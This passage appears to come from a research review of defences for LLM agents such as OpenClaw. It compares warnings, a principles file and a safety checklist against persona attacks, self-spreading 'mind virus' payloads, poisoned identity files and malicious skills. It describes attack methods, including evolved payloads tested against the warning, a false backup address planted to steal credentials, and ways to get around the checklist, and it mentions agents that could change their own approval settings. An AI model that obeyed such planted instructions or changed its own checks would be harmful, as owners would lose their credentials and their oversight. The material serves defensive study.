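| Persona and warning about bad personas | 5.0% | 6.9% | 48.5% | 18.8% |
| Rephrased persona | 30.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Persona and safety-first prompt | 18.5% | 26.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

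None of the defences restored even half of the original refusals. The warning had very little effect on GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because a cheerful, self-mocking character does not look like a bad persona. The persona kept much of its effect when GPT-4o rephrased it, so the effect seems to depend more on the character than on the exact words. Rephrasing would probably do even less against an order to import a particular package, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the order.

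Zhang and colleagues measured only refusals in this test. The persona had barely increased harmful answers on AdvBench even without a defence, so there was little harm to prevent. A better test would combine the persona with the persuasive jailbreak PAP and count harmful answers with and without each defence.

Papadopoulos and colleagues had much more success with a warning about a specific threat. They added one paragraph to OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, explaining that some agents carry "mind viruses" and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. They wrote the paragraph with an LLM in a single attempt, and it stopped all four of their harmful or unwanted payloads from spreading. Some of the protected agents persuaded infected ones to remove the instructions from their own SOUL.md files.

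The researchers then tried to evolve payloads to get around the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran the search for 15 generations and tested more than 150 payloads, and the LLM that wrote new versions could read the full record of earlier failures. No payload spread beyond the first new agent. The best one, which disguised its advertisement as a harmless test marker, infected that agent about 5% of the time. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on, so the warning prevented spread more reliably than it prevented the action.

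The warning seems to work because it tells the agent to look for explicit self-copying instructions, which these payloads need. Most role-setting attacks contain no such instructions. A false backup address or a poisoned coding rule needs to influence only one agent, so the warning would give little protection against it. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak telling the agent to ignore its system prompt might defeat the warning, and they ran the search against only one model.

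### Principles compared with a checklist

Wang and colleagues compared three texts meant to make OpenClaw more careful when it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was a list of safety facts in MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible. Another was a set of principles in AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third was GuardianClaw, a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with serious consequences. The table shows how often the agent took the harmful action.

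| Defence | No poisoning | Poisoned identity files | False facts | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 36.2% | 35.8% | 76.9% |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 49.2% | 55.0% | 75.4% |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 76.2% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Checklist loaded at the start | 1.7% | 9.2% | 17.5% | 63.8% |

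The checklist requires the agent to trace an action to a clear, specific instruction from the owner. If the action rests only on stored notes or an inferred habit, the agent must ask for confirmation. It must also consider whether it can undo the action, whether many items would be affected, whether mild words such as "routine" hide the action's impact, and whether an instruction makes sense coming from its source.

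This fits the case of the false backup address well. USER.md contains the address, but the owner has never explicitly told the agent to send credentials there, so the agent should stop and ask. The principles in AGENTS.md also call for confirmation, but they are more general and don't include the point that stored notes are weak evidence of what the owner wants.

Wang and colleagues think the checklist performs differently because it works at the level of actions, while the other two defences only add information that the poisoned text can override. But the checklist is also text that the model has to follow. It differs from the principles in both its wording and how the agent loads it, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. Loading clearly matters, because the same checklist lowered the success rate of identity attacks only to 76.2% when it was installed but not loaded. The agent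 did not open it on its own, even before sensitive actions. Wang and colleagues recommend that the software load it automatically at the start of each session.

The researchers counted any request for confirmation as a successful defence, but they did not report how often an agent with the checklist interrupted legitimate work. An owner who receives too many questions may start approving them without reading them. The researchers also did not revise their attacks to get around the checklist. An attacker who can edit USER.md might add a claim that the owner has already confirmed all backups, or try to change the checklist file itself.

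The checklist did least against malicious skills, because it cannot cover commands hidden in a program that the agent runs without reading.

### Checks outside the model

Software can enforce some of the same checks without relying on the model to apply them. It could allow credentials to be uploaded only to addresses the owner has entered on a separate screen. This would have blocked the false backup address however convincing the entry in USER.md was. A list of approved packages would have blocked PackHallu's substitute, and requiring human approval for public posts could have stopped the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. For skills that contain programs, Wang and colleagues suggest signed code, mandatory human approval and a sandbox that limits what a program can reach.

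These checks work only if the agent cannot change them. One coding agent in *Takedown* could change its own approval setting, and OpenClaw's agent could previously change some security settings. The lists of approved addresses and packages must therefore be stored where the agent can read but not edit them, under the same kind of permission that protects the role setting.
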